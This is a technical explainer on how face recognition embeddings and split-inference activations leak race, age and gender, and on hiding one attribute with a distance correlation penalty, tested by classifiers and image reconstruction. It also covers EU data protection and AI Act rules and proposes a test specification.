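# Hiding one sensitive attribute, such as race or age, in face representations and testing the protection by image reconstruction

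## What a face representation reveals and who can read it

A face representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture of a face. Phones, border gates and police systems use these lists to decide whether two pictures show the same person. People cannot read the numbers, but a second program can often predict the person's gender, ethnicity or age from them, even when nobody built the first network for that purpose. Attribute protection means trying to remove one such property, the sensitive attribute (written S), from the representation while keeping the rest useful. Leakage is how well an attacker can predict S from the representation, compared with guessing.

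### From a picture to an embedding

A neural network is a stack of layers. The first layer receives the pixels of a picture, and each layer combines its inputs using weights learned in training and passes the results to the next. The numbers that an intermediate layer produces are called activations. A face recognition network ends in a single vector, the embedding, which has 128 numbers in FaceNet and 512 in ArcFace, two widely used networks. To compare two pictures, the system measures the distance between their embeddings and accepts them as the same person if the distance is small enough. When somebody enrols, the system stores their embedding, or a transformed version of it, as a template for later comparisons.

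Training a face recognition network takes only identity labels. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which falls when pictures of one person get nearby embeddings and pictures of different people get distant ones. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured an average distance of 0.290 between pictures of the same person and 0.996 between pictures of different people for one ArcFace network. The loss doesn't include gender, yet when they plotted the embeddings of celebrity pictures, male and female faces fell into clearly separate regions for both FaceNet and ArcFace.

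A flattened plot can mislead, so the researchers also compared distances between face representations directly, for 1,965 people and 40 attributes. For a large majority of the attributes, the typical distance between two people who shared the attribute differed from the typical distance between two who did not. The effect was strongest for attributes that rarely change between pictures of one person, such as being male or bald, and weak for smiling. This is roughly what one would expect, because knowing someone's gender narrows down who they are. The training loss is also equally low for any arrangement that keeps people far enough apart, so nothing in training pushes the network to scatter men and women at random.

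Training a network to identify faces reduces the information it encodes about other attributes. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, followed two such networks through training and estimated how much information their layers held about age, sex and the sideways turn of the head. Information about all three declined, fastest for head turn and slowest for age, but none of it disappeared completely. In the final embedding, age remained the most readable, followed by sex.

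Networks trained for tasks other than recognition can also reveal sensitive attributes. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small network only to tell male from female faces, then predicted race from its last internal layer with 62.2% accuracy. Always guessing the most common race would have scored 42.5%. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in their data, so race could not simply be inferred from gender. Accuracy stayed between 60.8% and 62.0% even when they trained the gender network on faces of a single race. Leaving an attribute out of the training labels therefore does not keep it out of the representation.

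### Measuring leakage and recognition

The most general measure of leakage is mutual information, the amount of uncertainty about S that disappears once somebody sees the representation Z:

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

Here H(S) is the entropy of S, the uncertainty about S before seeing the representation Z, and H(S | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The mutual information is 1 bit if half the faces are female and the representation determines every face's gender, and 0 if the representation is independent of gender.

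Nobody can compute the mutual information I(S; Z) between the sensitive attribute S and the representation Z exactly when Z is a vector of several hundred numbers. But Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) prove in *TEMPER* that an attacker's success gives a lower bound. I(S; Z) is at least H(S) minus the attacker's average log loss, a penalty that grows when the attacker gives the true answer a low probability. An attacker who beats guessing therefore shows that the information is there, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it is absent, since a better attacker might succeed.

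Most studies report plain accuracy, which is misleading when groups differ in size. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2025) uses CelebSet, a dataset in which about 80% of the pictures are labeled "White". A program that always answers "White" is therefore about 80% accurate on it without using the face representation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each group. With four groups, the same program's balanced accuracy is 25%, which is chance level; with two groups, chance is 50%.

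Leakage figures mean little without a measure of recognition accuracy, because a representation that is identical for every face leaks nothing but can't be used to tell people apart. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. An FMR of 0.1% means that it accepts one in a thousand. The true match rate (TMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it accepts at the same threshold. At a TMR of 97.6%, the system accepts 976 out of a thousand and wrongly rejects the other 24, which is a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2.4%. A looser threshold raises both TMR and FMR, so a TMR always needs to be reported with its FMR.

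### What attackers have found in templates

In the broadest survey, *Beyond Identity* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues trained a single classifier to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace templates. Forty of the attributes were labelled in one dataset and 73 in another, with some overlap (gender is in both). The team called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all test faces, and predictable if it exceeded 90% only on the half where the classifier was most confident. Thirty-nine attributes were easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable. Demographic attributes were mostly easy to predict, as were hairstyle, hair colour, beards, glasses and makeup, while skin, mouth shape and lighting were hard.

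Hair and makeup are surprisingly readable from face representations, since a recognition network should ignore whatever a person can change overnight, and Leroy and colleagues found that the attributes fixed for each person shape the distances between representations most. Both findings can hold because a trained classifier can pick up a faint but consistent signal that barely affects any distance. For some accessories, the classifier may also be detecting gender, since in one of the datasets the lipstick, earrings and makeup labels belong mostly to female faces.

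The survey also shows how much measured leakage depends on the attacker. The classifier recognised gender from ArcFace templates with 98.4% balanced accuracy on the larger dataset but only 83.9% on the smaller one, where Terhörst and colleagues had discarded many doubtful labels and had less training data. They expected more data to raise the lower figure. They also declined to conclude that the 39 hard attributes were absent, for the reason given above.

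For a recent baseline, Öztürk and colleagues trained four types of classifier on labelled templates from one dataset and tested them on unseen people from other datasets. The strongest predicted gender from unprotected ArcFace embeddings with 96.0% balanced accuracy and a four-group ethnicity label (African, Asian, Caucasian, Indian) with 90.0%. The same embeddings gave a true match rate of 97.6% at a false match rate of 0.1%. Here too, the choice of attacker mattered a great deal. A linear classifier reached only 65.1% on gender, compared with 95.8% for a neural network, so testing with the linear one alone would have suggested that the embeddings reveal little about gender.

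Kaushik and colleagues add age, and a second recognition network, AdaFace.

| Study | Network | Test faces | Gender | Age | Ethnicity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öztürk and colleagues | ArcFace | IJB-C (gender), RFW (ethnicity) | 96.0% | – | 90.0% | balanced accuracy |
| Kaushik and colleagues | ArcFace | CelebSet | 98.1% | 87.7% | 98.8% | accuracy |
| Kaushik and colleagues | ArcFace | Chicago Face Database | 95.3% | 94.4% | 92.0% | accuracy |
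| Kaushik and colleagues | AdaFace | CelebSet | 96.9% | 90.3% | 96.3% | accuracy |
| Kaushik and colleagues | AdaFace | Chicago Face Database | 95.0% | 95.0% | 91.7% | accuracy |

The CelebSet rows deserve some caution. Guessing alone would score about 80% on ethnicity, and a classifier may partly be recognising individuals, because the dataset has more than 72,000 pictures of only 80 people. The Chicago Face Database has 597 people in more evenly sized groups, and leakage there is still above 90% for all three attributes.

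### Where a representation leaves its owner's control

Split inference, also called collaborative inference, is one way a face representation can reach a server. When a phone is too weak to run a whole network, the developer can cut the network in two. The phone, or client, runs the early layers on the picture x and sends the activations z = f_c(x) to a server, which runs the remaining layers to obtain the answer f_s(z). Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) write in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* that activations are "not private by construction" and that earlier attacks have repeatedly recovered the input from them. They reject the common description of split inference as private, which is based on the picture never leaving the phone.

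How much the transmitted activations reveal depends on where the network is cut. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) notes that early layers keep more of the picture, while deeper ones keep mostly what the final decision needs and are harder to turn back into an image. A weak phone can run only a few layers, so it sends more revealing activations. The assumed attacker is usually an honest-but-curious server, whose operator runs the protocol correctly but studies whatever arrives. Many defences against such a server try to make the whole picture unrecoverable, which is a broader aim than hiding only race or only age. *InfoDecom* (2025), for instance, treats the visual recognisability of the input as the private information, rather than any particular attribute.

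The other source of leakage is the template database. People enrol to be recognised, but anyone who obtains their templates, by theft or through sharing, can infer information they never disclosed. Öztürk and colleagues point out that European data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data. A cloud service that receives a face or an embedding for a recognition task can also infer such information without the person's knowledge.

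Operators that store face templates rarely retrain the recognition network, because a new network would change every embedding and every enrolled person would have to enrol again. Protection for templates therefore usually has to be post-hoc removal, which transforms the embeddings a finished network produces. In split inference, the developer can more easily build protection into the network's training.

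### Two kinds of attacker

The direct way to infer a stranger's race from their face representation is to train a classifier on labelled examples, as Song and Shmatikov describe. This field may call someone who does this a label-trained attacker. The attacker gathers pictures of other faces with known race labels, runs them through the same network to get their representations, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the representation. The attacker then applies the classifier to the stranger's representation. The attacker must be able to run the network but does not need to see inside it, and the labelled pictures can come from a different source than the stranger's.

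A reconstruction attacker needs no labels for race or any other attribute. The attacker pairs pictures with their representations and trains a second network, a decoder, to turn the representation back into the picture. If the rebuilt face shows the person's race, anyone who looks at the picture can see it, along with much else. The method suits activations, which often keep the layout of the image, but embeddings are also vulnerable. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *FaceLinkGen* that existing generators can produce a recognisable face from an embedding alone.

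### Two meanings of "without supervising the attacker"

*NoPeek* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2020), an early method for protecting activations, tested its protection of race with a reconstruction attacker that was "never supervised about the image's attributes". The attacker's decoder was given pictures and activations but no race labels. The quoted phrase describes the attacker used in the test, although similar wording could describe a defence.

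The other meaning concerns how the defender trains the network. In adversarial training, a common approach, the defender trains a mock attacker alongside the network. The mock attacker tries to predict S, and the defender adjusts the network until the mock attacker fails. To avoid training two models together, Vepakomma and colleagues added a dependence penalty to the loss. This term grows with the statistical dependence between the activations and the attribute, and a formula gives its value directly from each batch of data. The defender still needs race labels to compute the penalty, but no longer needs to train a mock attacker.

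How a defence is trained does not determine how it is tested. Öztürk and colleagues train their transformation against an auxiliary classifier, then measure leakage with new attackers who have labels. A defender could also train with a penalty and face those same attackers, or train against a mock attacker and be tested only by image reconstruction. Both choices affect how far a result can be trusted. A defence tuned against one mock attacker may defeat that attacker and few others, which is a reason to want a penalty that needs no mock attacker. A test without labels shows what leaks to somebody who was not looking for race. But even if a reconstructed face hides race from a viewer, a classifier trained on labels may still detect it in the representation.

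## Choosing the attribute, the attacker and the limits of the promise

A developer who wants to hide race has to define it before training, because a dependence penalty acts only on what the labels record, and face datasets use different categories. The Chicago Face Database, as Kaushik and colleagues used it, has Asian, Black, Latino and White faces. RFW, the test set on which Öztürk and colleagues measured ethnicity leakage, has African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. RFW has no separate Latino group, the Chicago set has no Indian group, and neither has a category for people of mixed descent. A representation that hides the groups in one dataset may still reveal those in the other.

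### Coding and labelling the attribute

Race categories have no order, so their codes shouldn't create one. If a developer numbers the RFW groups 0 to 3 alphabetically, a penalty computed from distances between codes would treat African and Indian faces as three times as far apart as African and Asian faces. One-hot coding avoids this by giving each group its own coordinate, so that African becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), Asian (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Any two different groups are then √2 apart.

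Sorting ages into bands loses information. CelebSet has one band for ages 23 to 40 and another for 41 to 59, so a 40-year-old counts as the same age as a 23-year-old but not as a 41-year-old. The Chicago bands end at 24, 27, 32 and 56, so "age accuracy" refers to a different task on each dataset. A developer who wants to hide or preserve age is better off working in years.

The source of the labels also matters. The Chicago database doesn't record true ages, so Kaushik and colleagues used ratings of how old each face looked, rounded to whole years. Apparent age may be the right target if the concern is somebody looking at a rebuilt face, but hiding it doesn't guarantee that true age is hidden.

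Wrong labels make a defence look better than it is. If a tenth of the labels in a balanced two-group test set are wrong at random, an attacker who classifies 60% of the faces correctly will agree with only 58% of the labels (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). A random error rate of e reduces the attacker's measured margin over 50% to 1 − 2e times the true margin. Errors in the training labels do harm too, because the penalty then acts partly on something other than race. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct for. If a program labelled the faces, an attacker can learn the program's mistakes along with the attribute. Labelling a sample of the test faces a second time would at least give an estimate of e.

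The defender needs labels for the penalty even if the attacker in the test has none. Without labels, a defender can only remove information indiscriminately. Öztürk and colleagues tried this with principal component analysis, keeping only the directions along which embeddings vary most. At settings where gender leakage was at most 52.5%, the system accepted no more than 5.1% of same-person comparisons at a false match rate of 0.1%. Their own method, which uses gender labels, accepted 82.4%.

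CelebSet has 464 pictures labelled Asian out of more than 72,000, so a random training batch of 64 pictures would usually contain none, and the penalty could not act on that group in those batches. Öztürk and colleagues avoid this by drawing the same number of people from every group for each batch.

### Why recognition limits what anyone can promise

No representation can identify people perfectly and also hide a fixed attribute of theirs. Write Y for a person's identity. If each person has one race label, S is a function of Y: whoever knows the person can know the label. Now suppose that the representation Z determines Y. Then Z determines S as well, and no uncertainty about S remains once somebody has Z:

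H(S | Z) = 0

Complete hiding would require H(S | Z) = H(S), which is above zero whenever more than one group occurs. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that removing an attribute necessarily lowers recognition accuracy. The 82.4% above compares with 97.6% for the unmodified embeddings.

The same reasoning gives a minimum price. Since S is a function of Y, the remaining uncertainty about S can't exceed the remaining uncertainty about Y:

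H(S | Z) ≤ H(Y | Z)

To hide completely which of two equally common groups a person belongs to, a representation must keep H(S | Z) at 1 bit. It then leaves at least 1 bit of uncertainty about identity, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely people. With four equally common groups, the minimum is 2 bits, or four equally likely people. Identifying one person in a million takes about 20 bits, so the theoretical minimum loss of identity information is small, and existing methods may well lose more than necessary.

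An attacker can also exploit the link from identity to attribute by matching an unlabelled representation to a labelled one of the same person and copying the label. No removal method can prevent this without breaking recognition. Öztürk and colleagues therefore measure leakage only on people outside the attacker's labelled set. They excluded 4 people from one test set and 552 from the other because their names also appeared in the training data. Attribute removal does little to protect people whose labelled pictures are easy to find, which includes most public figures.

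The argument applies less well to age than to race or gender. Pictures of one person can span decades, so identity determines age only together with the date of the picture.

If the task is age estimation, the conflict with recognition disappears, because the network has no need to keep identity. In the extreme case the representation could be a single number, the estimated age. That number reveals nothing about race if every group has the same spread of ages. If the spreads differ, some leakage is unavoidable. Whoever can compute the age A from Z can use it to guess race, so

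I(S; Z) ≥ I(S; A)

If two racial groups are equal in size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other are over 30, an attacker who knows these figures can guess race from age alone with 60% accuracy. No defence that preserves exact age can reduce the attacker's accuracy below 60%. A test of whether the network hides race should therefore use groups with the same age distribution.

In either task, a developer can honestly promise only a ceiling on the success of stated attackers against people the attackers have not labelled. Öztürk and colleagues call leakage near chance when their best attacker has a balanced accuracy of at most 52.5% for two groups or 27.5% for four. They set these limits slightly above chance because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The developer also has to state which data the attackers trained on. When the team trained new attackers on faces from the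 same source as the test faces, the best attacker's balanced accuracy exceeded 27.5% for every ethnicity setting of the method they tested.

### What stays readable, and how noise and encryption compare

Hiding race leaves other attributes readable, except to the extent that they help predict race. Öztürk and colleagues remove either gender or ethnicity in each model, and leave removing several attributes at once to future work.

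Information about features that correlate with race, such as skin tone, can survive even if Z is fully independent of race. Anything computed from Z would also be independent of race, so a skin-tone estimate could not differ systematically between groups. But it could still show whether a person is lighter or darker than is usual for their group. An attacker who knows the person's group from another source, such as a name or an address, could combine the two to estimate the person's actual skin tone. In practice, a penalty only reduces dependence, so weaker traces of hair texture or face shape may survive as well.

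The main alternatives protect the whole representation. Kaushik and colleagues tested several on the same embeddings:

- PolyProtect passes the embedding through polynomials with secret, user-specific coefficients, to make the original embedding hard to recover.
- Differential privacy, in their version, adds random noise to every number in the embedding. A smaller "privacy budget" means more noise.
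- Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so it can compare two embeddings without seeing either.

They also compressed each embedding to 64 numbers to speed up the encrypted calculations. The table gives their results for ArcFace on the Chicago Face Database. Identification is the share of pictures that the system assigned to the right person. The other columns give the area under the curve (AUC), roughly the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. As with balanced accuracy, unequal group sizes don't inflate the AUC.

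| Protection | Identification | Gender AUC | Age AUC | Ethnicity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PolyProtect | 85.0% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Compression and PolyProtect | 84.3% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Noise | 0.2% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Compression and encryption | 84.4% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Compression, encryption and PolyProtect | 84.3% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

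PolyProtect shows that a transformation can be hard to reverse and still leave gender, age and ethnicity almost perfectly readable, since a classifier needs only a consistent pattern and not the original embedding. Whole-input protection of this kind is therefore no substitute for removing race, and removing race does not stop somebody from rebuilding the rest of the face.

Noise hid the attributes by destroying the embedding. Kaushik and colleagues recommend a privacy budget of 0.1 or less and assume that two embeddings can be at most 2 apart, so the noise has a typical size of 2 / 0.1 = 20. A typical number in a 512-number embedding of length 1 is about 0.04, so the noise is hundreds of times larger than the signal. Identification fell to 0.2%, about what random guessing among 597 people would achieve. Less noise would preserve more of the identity, but also more of everything else, including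 race, because the noise is added to the whole embedding. The study's plain accuracy of 77.8% on ethnicity under noise is hard to reconcile with this account, because the largest group makes up only 33% of the people and the AUC was 0.51.

Encryption did far better, as expected, because ciphertext should look random to anyone without the key. The attacker in this test was a classifier trained on the characters of the encrypted text, so its failure mainly confirms that the encryption worked. The protection lasts only while the key stays secret, because anyone who obtains it can recover the compressed PolyProtect version, from which a classifier predicts ethnicity with an AUC of 0.98.

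Encryption is also slow. Computing the similarity of encrypted 512-number embeddings took about 9.5 seconds, and compressing them to 64 numbers reduced this to 1.1 seconds. The server can only add and multiply, so the team had to replace the inverse square root in the similarity formula with a degree-8 polynomial. Running the remaining layers of a neural network this way would require similar substitutes for many more operations.

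Encryption therefore suits a server that only has to compare templates and never needs to decrypt them. Attribute-specific protection is for when someone has to work with the unencrypted representation, as the server usually does in split inference. A developer can also use both, so that a stolen key exposes only representations that contain little information about race.

### European law in late 2026

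According to Bureau of AI's *Special Category Data*, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless a specific condition applies, such as explicit consent. Age and gender are not on the Article 9 list, but biometric data used to identify somebody uniquely are. A recognition template therefore remains subject to Article 9 however well it hides race, although hiding race can reduce the harm if the database is stolen.

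Race labels for training fall under the same article, so a developer needs a legal basis for holding them. The EU's AI Act provides one for correcting bias, originally only for providers of high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the provision to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. In January, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary. The final text includes that requirement.

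Article 4a comes with conditions that affect how a developer can work:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose.
- Other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data, which makes it hard to hand the labels to an outside tester.
- The developer must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Testing a later version may then require new labels.

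The article covers bias detection and correction. A developer who removes race because the network makes more mistakes on one group could plausibly rely on it. It is much less clear whether a developer who only wants to hide race from an attacker could, and that developer would probably need consent or another GDPR condition.

The AI Act also regulates systems that sort people by their faces. The consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to assign people to categories based on their biometric data, unless this function is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Article 5 bans biometric categorisation systems that infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life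 or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the 2026 amendment kept it and added others. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer may still label such a training set by race if the GDPR allows it.

A label-trained attacker built to test a defence is a program that infers race from faces. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies. It is safer to run such attackers only on research datasets, never on actual users' representations.

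The Article 5 ban does not cover age estimators, because age is not among the listed attributes. An age estimator may still count as biometric categorisation, in which case its operator must inform the people exposed to it. Whether it is high-risk is less clear, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", while the accompanying recital refers to the GDPR's special categories, which do not include age. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Annex III rules apply from 2 December 2027.

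The GDPR may change. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a highly critical account by a privacy campaign group, the member states approved a text on 21 October 2026 that would generally let companies process personal data "in the context of AI" without consent. The wider proposal has also included an exception for incidental or residual sensitive data in AI systems, which could matter for representations that reveal race by accident. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* lists this exception among the points needing clarification. Neither change was law in late 2026, so a project starting then has to plan around the existing Article 9.

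### A specification for hiding race and keeping age

Suppose a phone sends activations to a server that estimates the user's age, and the developer wants to hide the user's race from the server's operator. Writing down the passing scores before training prevents the developer from choosing them to fit the results.

The test set has to be large enough that the margin of error is no wider than the gap between chance and the pass mark. That gap is 2.5 percentage points for the near-chance limit of Öztürk and colleagues (27.5%, against 25% for chance). With four equal groups and one picture per person, the 95% margin of error around chance is about 2.5 points for 1,150 people and about 3.5 points for 597, the size of the Chicago Face Database. The other numerical marks below are illustrative, and a real service would set its own to suit its needs. If a version fails, the developer should test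 the next one on new faces, since repeated tuning against one test set would eventually produce a pass by luck.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Representation | The activations that the phone sends to the server |
| Attribute to hide | Race, in four groups defined in writing, with one-hot codes |
| Task to keep | Age in years |
| Test faces | At least 1,150 people who appear in no training set, with equal numbers and matching ages in each group |
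| Label quality | A second labelling of 200 test faces, with the rate of disagreement reported |
| Pass mark for age | Average error no more than 0.5 years above that of the same network trained without the penalty |
| Pass mark for label-trained attackers | Balanced accuracy of at most 27.5% for the best of at least four types, including attackers trained on faces from the same source as the test faces |
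| Pass mark for the reconstruction attacker | Balanced accuracy of at most 27.5% when a separate classifier judges race from the rebuilt faces |
| Check on the attackers | Balanced accuracy above 60% for the same attacks on the unprotected network; otherwise the test is too weak to count |
| Outside the promise | Identity, gender and all other attributes; anyone whose labelled pictures the attacker already holds |
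| Legal basis | The GDPR condition for holding race labels, recorded before collection starts |

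## Training with a distance correlation penalty on one attribute

For the dependence penalty in NoPeek, Vepakomma and colleagues use distance correlation (DCOR), a number between 0 and 1. Their main loss applies it to the input pictures X and the activations Z:

a₁ · DCOR(X, Z) + a₂ · cross-entropy(true labels, predictions)

Cross-entropy is the log loss on the network's own task, and the weights a₁ and a₂ set the balance between protection and accuracy. Because X is the whole picture, this is whole-input protection. Replacing X with the sensitive attribute S aims the penalty at one attribute:

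a₁ · DCOR(S, Z) + a₂ · cross-entropy(true labels, predictions)

For the age estimator in the specification above, S is race, and the error in years can take the place of the cross-entropy.

### Computing distance correlation

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced the measure for two vectors that may differ in length, such as a race code of four numbers and a representation of several thousand. For a batch of n faces, the calculation has four steps:

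1. Compute the distance between every two representations, a_kl = |Z_k − Z_l|, and between every two attribute codes, b_kl = |S_k − S_l|.
2. Centre both tables of distances. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Call the results A_kl and B_kl.
3. Multiply matching entries and average the products: V²(Z, S) = (1/n²) Σ A_kl B_kl. This is the squared distance covariance.
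4. Normalise: R² = V²(Z, S) / √(V²(Z, Z) · V²(S, S)). The distance correlation is R.

Take four faces, two from each group, so that S = (0, 0, 1, 1), and let the representation be a single number, Z = (0, 1, 2, 3). The distances between the Z values have row means of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1.5 and an overall mean of 1.25. Centring them gives this table:

| | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
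| Face 1 | −1.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Face 2 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Face 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Face 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 |

The centred distances between the S codes are −0.5 within a group and 0.5 between groups. The products of the matching centred distances for Z and S add up to 6, so V²(Z, S) = 6/16 = 0.375. The same calculation gives 0.8125 for Z with itself and 0.25 for S with itself. So R² = 0.375 / √(0.8125 × 0.25) = 0.83, and the distance correlation is about 0.91.

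Now let Z = (0, 1, 0, 1). Each group contains one 0 and one 1, so Z gives no information about the group. The positive and negative products cancel, so the distance correlation is 0.

Ordinary correlation can also be 0 when Z reveals the group completely. With Z = (−1, 1, 0, 0), Z is −1 or 1 in one group and 0 in the other. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the ordinary correlation with S is 0, but the distance correlation is 0.67. Székely and colleagues show that the population value of the distance correlation, which an unlimited number of faces would give, is 0 only if Z and S are independent. They prove this by rewriting V² as a weighted difference between the joint distribution of Z and S and the distribution that independence would produce.

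With two equally large groups, V² has a simple meaning. It is one eighth of

2 × (mean distance between groups) − (mean distance within group 0) − (mean distance within group 1)

In the first example this is (2 × 2 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 8 = 0.375, as before. The penalty therefore falls when faces from different groups lie no further apart than faces from the same group. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) points out that only distances matter, so rotating or shifting all the representations together doesn't change R. Multiplying them all by 10 doesn't change it either.

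Distance correlation does not measure how accurately an attacker can predict S. An attacker can predict S perfectly from both Z = (0, 1, 2, 3), where R is 0.91, and Z = (−1, 1, 0, 0), where R is 0.67.

### Codes for race and age

If each race has its own code value, the distance correlation between the code and the face representation is 0 exactly when the representation is independent of race. But training rarely reaches 0, so the choice of code determines which differences between races the penalty acts on most strongly.

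Suppose that four groups are equally common and that Z reveals only which of two pairs of groups a face belongs to. The attacker gains 1 bit about race, whichever groups form the pairs. With the alphabetical codes 0 to 3, however, the distance correlation depends on the pairing:

| What Z reveals | Codes 0 to 3 | One-hot codes |
|---|---|---|
| African or Asian, against Caucasian or Indian | 0.91 | 0.76 |
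| African or Caucasian, against Asian or Indian | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| African or Indian, against Asian or Caucasian | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Training with the numbered codes would therefore push the network harder to hide the first distinction than the other two, only because the categories were numbered alphabetically. One-hot codes avoid this by treating all three distinctions equally.

Age in years doesn't need one-hot coding, because the difference between two ages is meaningful. A 30-year-old is closer in age to a 31-year-old than to a 70-year-old, but one-hot codes would put all three equally far apart. In a small batch, where few people share an exact age, almost every distance between age codes would then be the same, giving the penalty almost no information about how the ages differ. Measuring age in months instead of years doesn't change the distance correlation.

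### The training loop

One training step for the age estimator runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch with equal numbers of faces from each racial group.
2. Run the pictures through the layers that will sit on the phone, and write the activations for each face as one long vector, Z.
3. Run Z through the remaining layers and compute the error in the predicted age.
4. Compute the distance correlation between Z and the one-hot race codes.
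5. Add the two terms with their weights, compute how the sum changes with each weight of the network, and adjust the network to lower it.

The penalty changes only the layers up to Z, while the age error changes every layer. Race labels are needed during training, but afterwards the phone needs only the picture.

The developer should apply the penalty to the last layer that runs on the phone. If its activations are independent of race, so is everything that later layers compute from them. Earlier activations don't have this protection, so running fewer layers on the phone requires retraining. Vepakomma and colleagues found that a fully connected layer, which can mix all its inputs freely, reaches a low distance correlation more easily than a convolutional layer, which processes a picture patch by patch. The right penalty weight therefore also depends on the layer.

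Developers have to find the weight by trial, because no formula gives it in advance. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained with a closely related penalty in *Deep Fair Learning* and tried nine settings on validation data. They discarded any that brought accuracy below 95% of the unpenalised network's and, from the rest, chose the one with the smallest differences between groups. For the age estimator, a developer could discard settings that raise the average error by more than 0.5 years, then choose the remaining one that protects best against attackers on validation faces.

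In split learning, the client and server also train together over a network, and the first activations reach the server before the penalty has had any effect. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore begin with a burn-in period, in which the client trains alone to reduce the dependence and sends nothing. *NoPeek-Infer* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by training the whole model in one place and dividing it between parties afterwards. It tests this version on face datasets, again with a penalty on the whole image. A company that trains its own age estimator and then installs the first half on phones could use this approach.

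The extra computation is modest, though it grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 256 faces needs tables of 65,536 distances. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, write the calculation as operations on whole matrices, which graphics processors do quickly. Unlike related measures such as HSIC, distance correlation has no kernel to choose and tune.

### Small batches overstate the dependence

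The distance correlation of a batch tends to be too high. If Z = (0, 1, 0, 1) again and the group labels are assigned at random, two faces to each group, the three ways to divide the faces into pairs give distance correlations of 0, 1 and 0. The average is 0.33, even though random labels contain no information about Z. The estimate can't be negative, so chance patterns in one batch never cancel those in another.

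The error grows with the length of the vectors. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference*, cite a proof that the estimate approaches 1 for two unrelated vectors of many independent numbers if the sample size stays fixed. A race code is short, so the effect is weaker, but it is still large. In the extreme case, all representations in a batch are equally far apart. With g equally large groups, the formula above then reduces to

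R = ((g − 1) / (n − 1))^(1/4)

| Faces in the batch | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Every value in the table should be 0. Real activations are correlated with one another and not equally far apart, so their bias is smaller. If each representation is one of only two values, for example, the average for unrelated labels in a batch of 64 is about 0.10 instead of 0.35. Training can therefore lower the penalty by discarding detail from the representation, even detail unrelated to race.

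A corrected estimate removes the bias. It changes the divisors in the centring step from n to n − 2 and from n² to (n − 1)(n − 2), leaves out each face's distance to itself, and divides the sum of products by n(n − 3). For the three ways of labelling four faces, the corrected R² values are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which average 0. The corrected R² is also 0 when all representations are equally far apart. *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* (2025) recommends the correction because it removes the bias.

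When the corrected R² is negative, it has no real square root, so R can't be calculated. Monroy-Castillo, Jácome and Cao (2024) found in *Improved distance correlation estimation* that this often happens when the variables are nearly independent. A penalty doesn't need R, so the developer can minimise the corrected R² or V² directly. Rounding negative values up to 0 would bring back the upward bias.

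Larger batches still help because they make the corrected estimate less noisy. A result from Gao and colleagues implies that, for long, unrelated vectors, the corrected R² has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n(n − 1)/2) for a batch of n faces, which is 0.022 for 64 faces and 0.006 for 256.

### The UTKFace experiments

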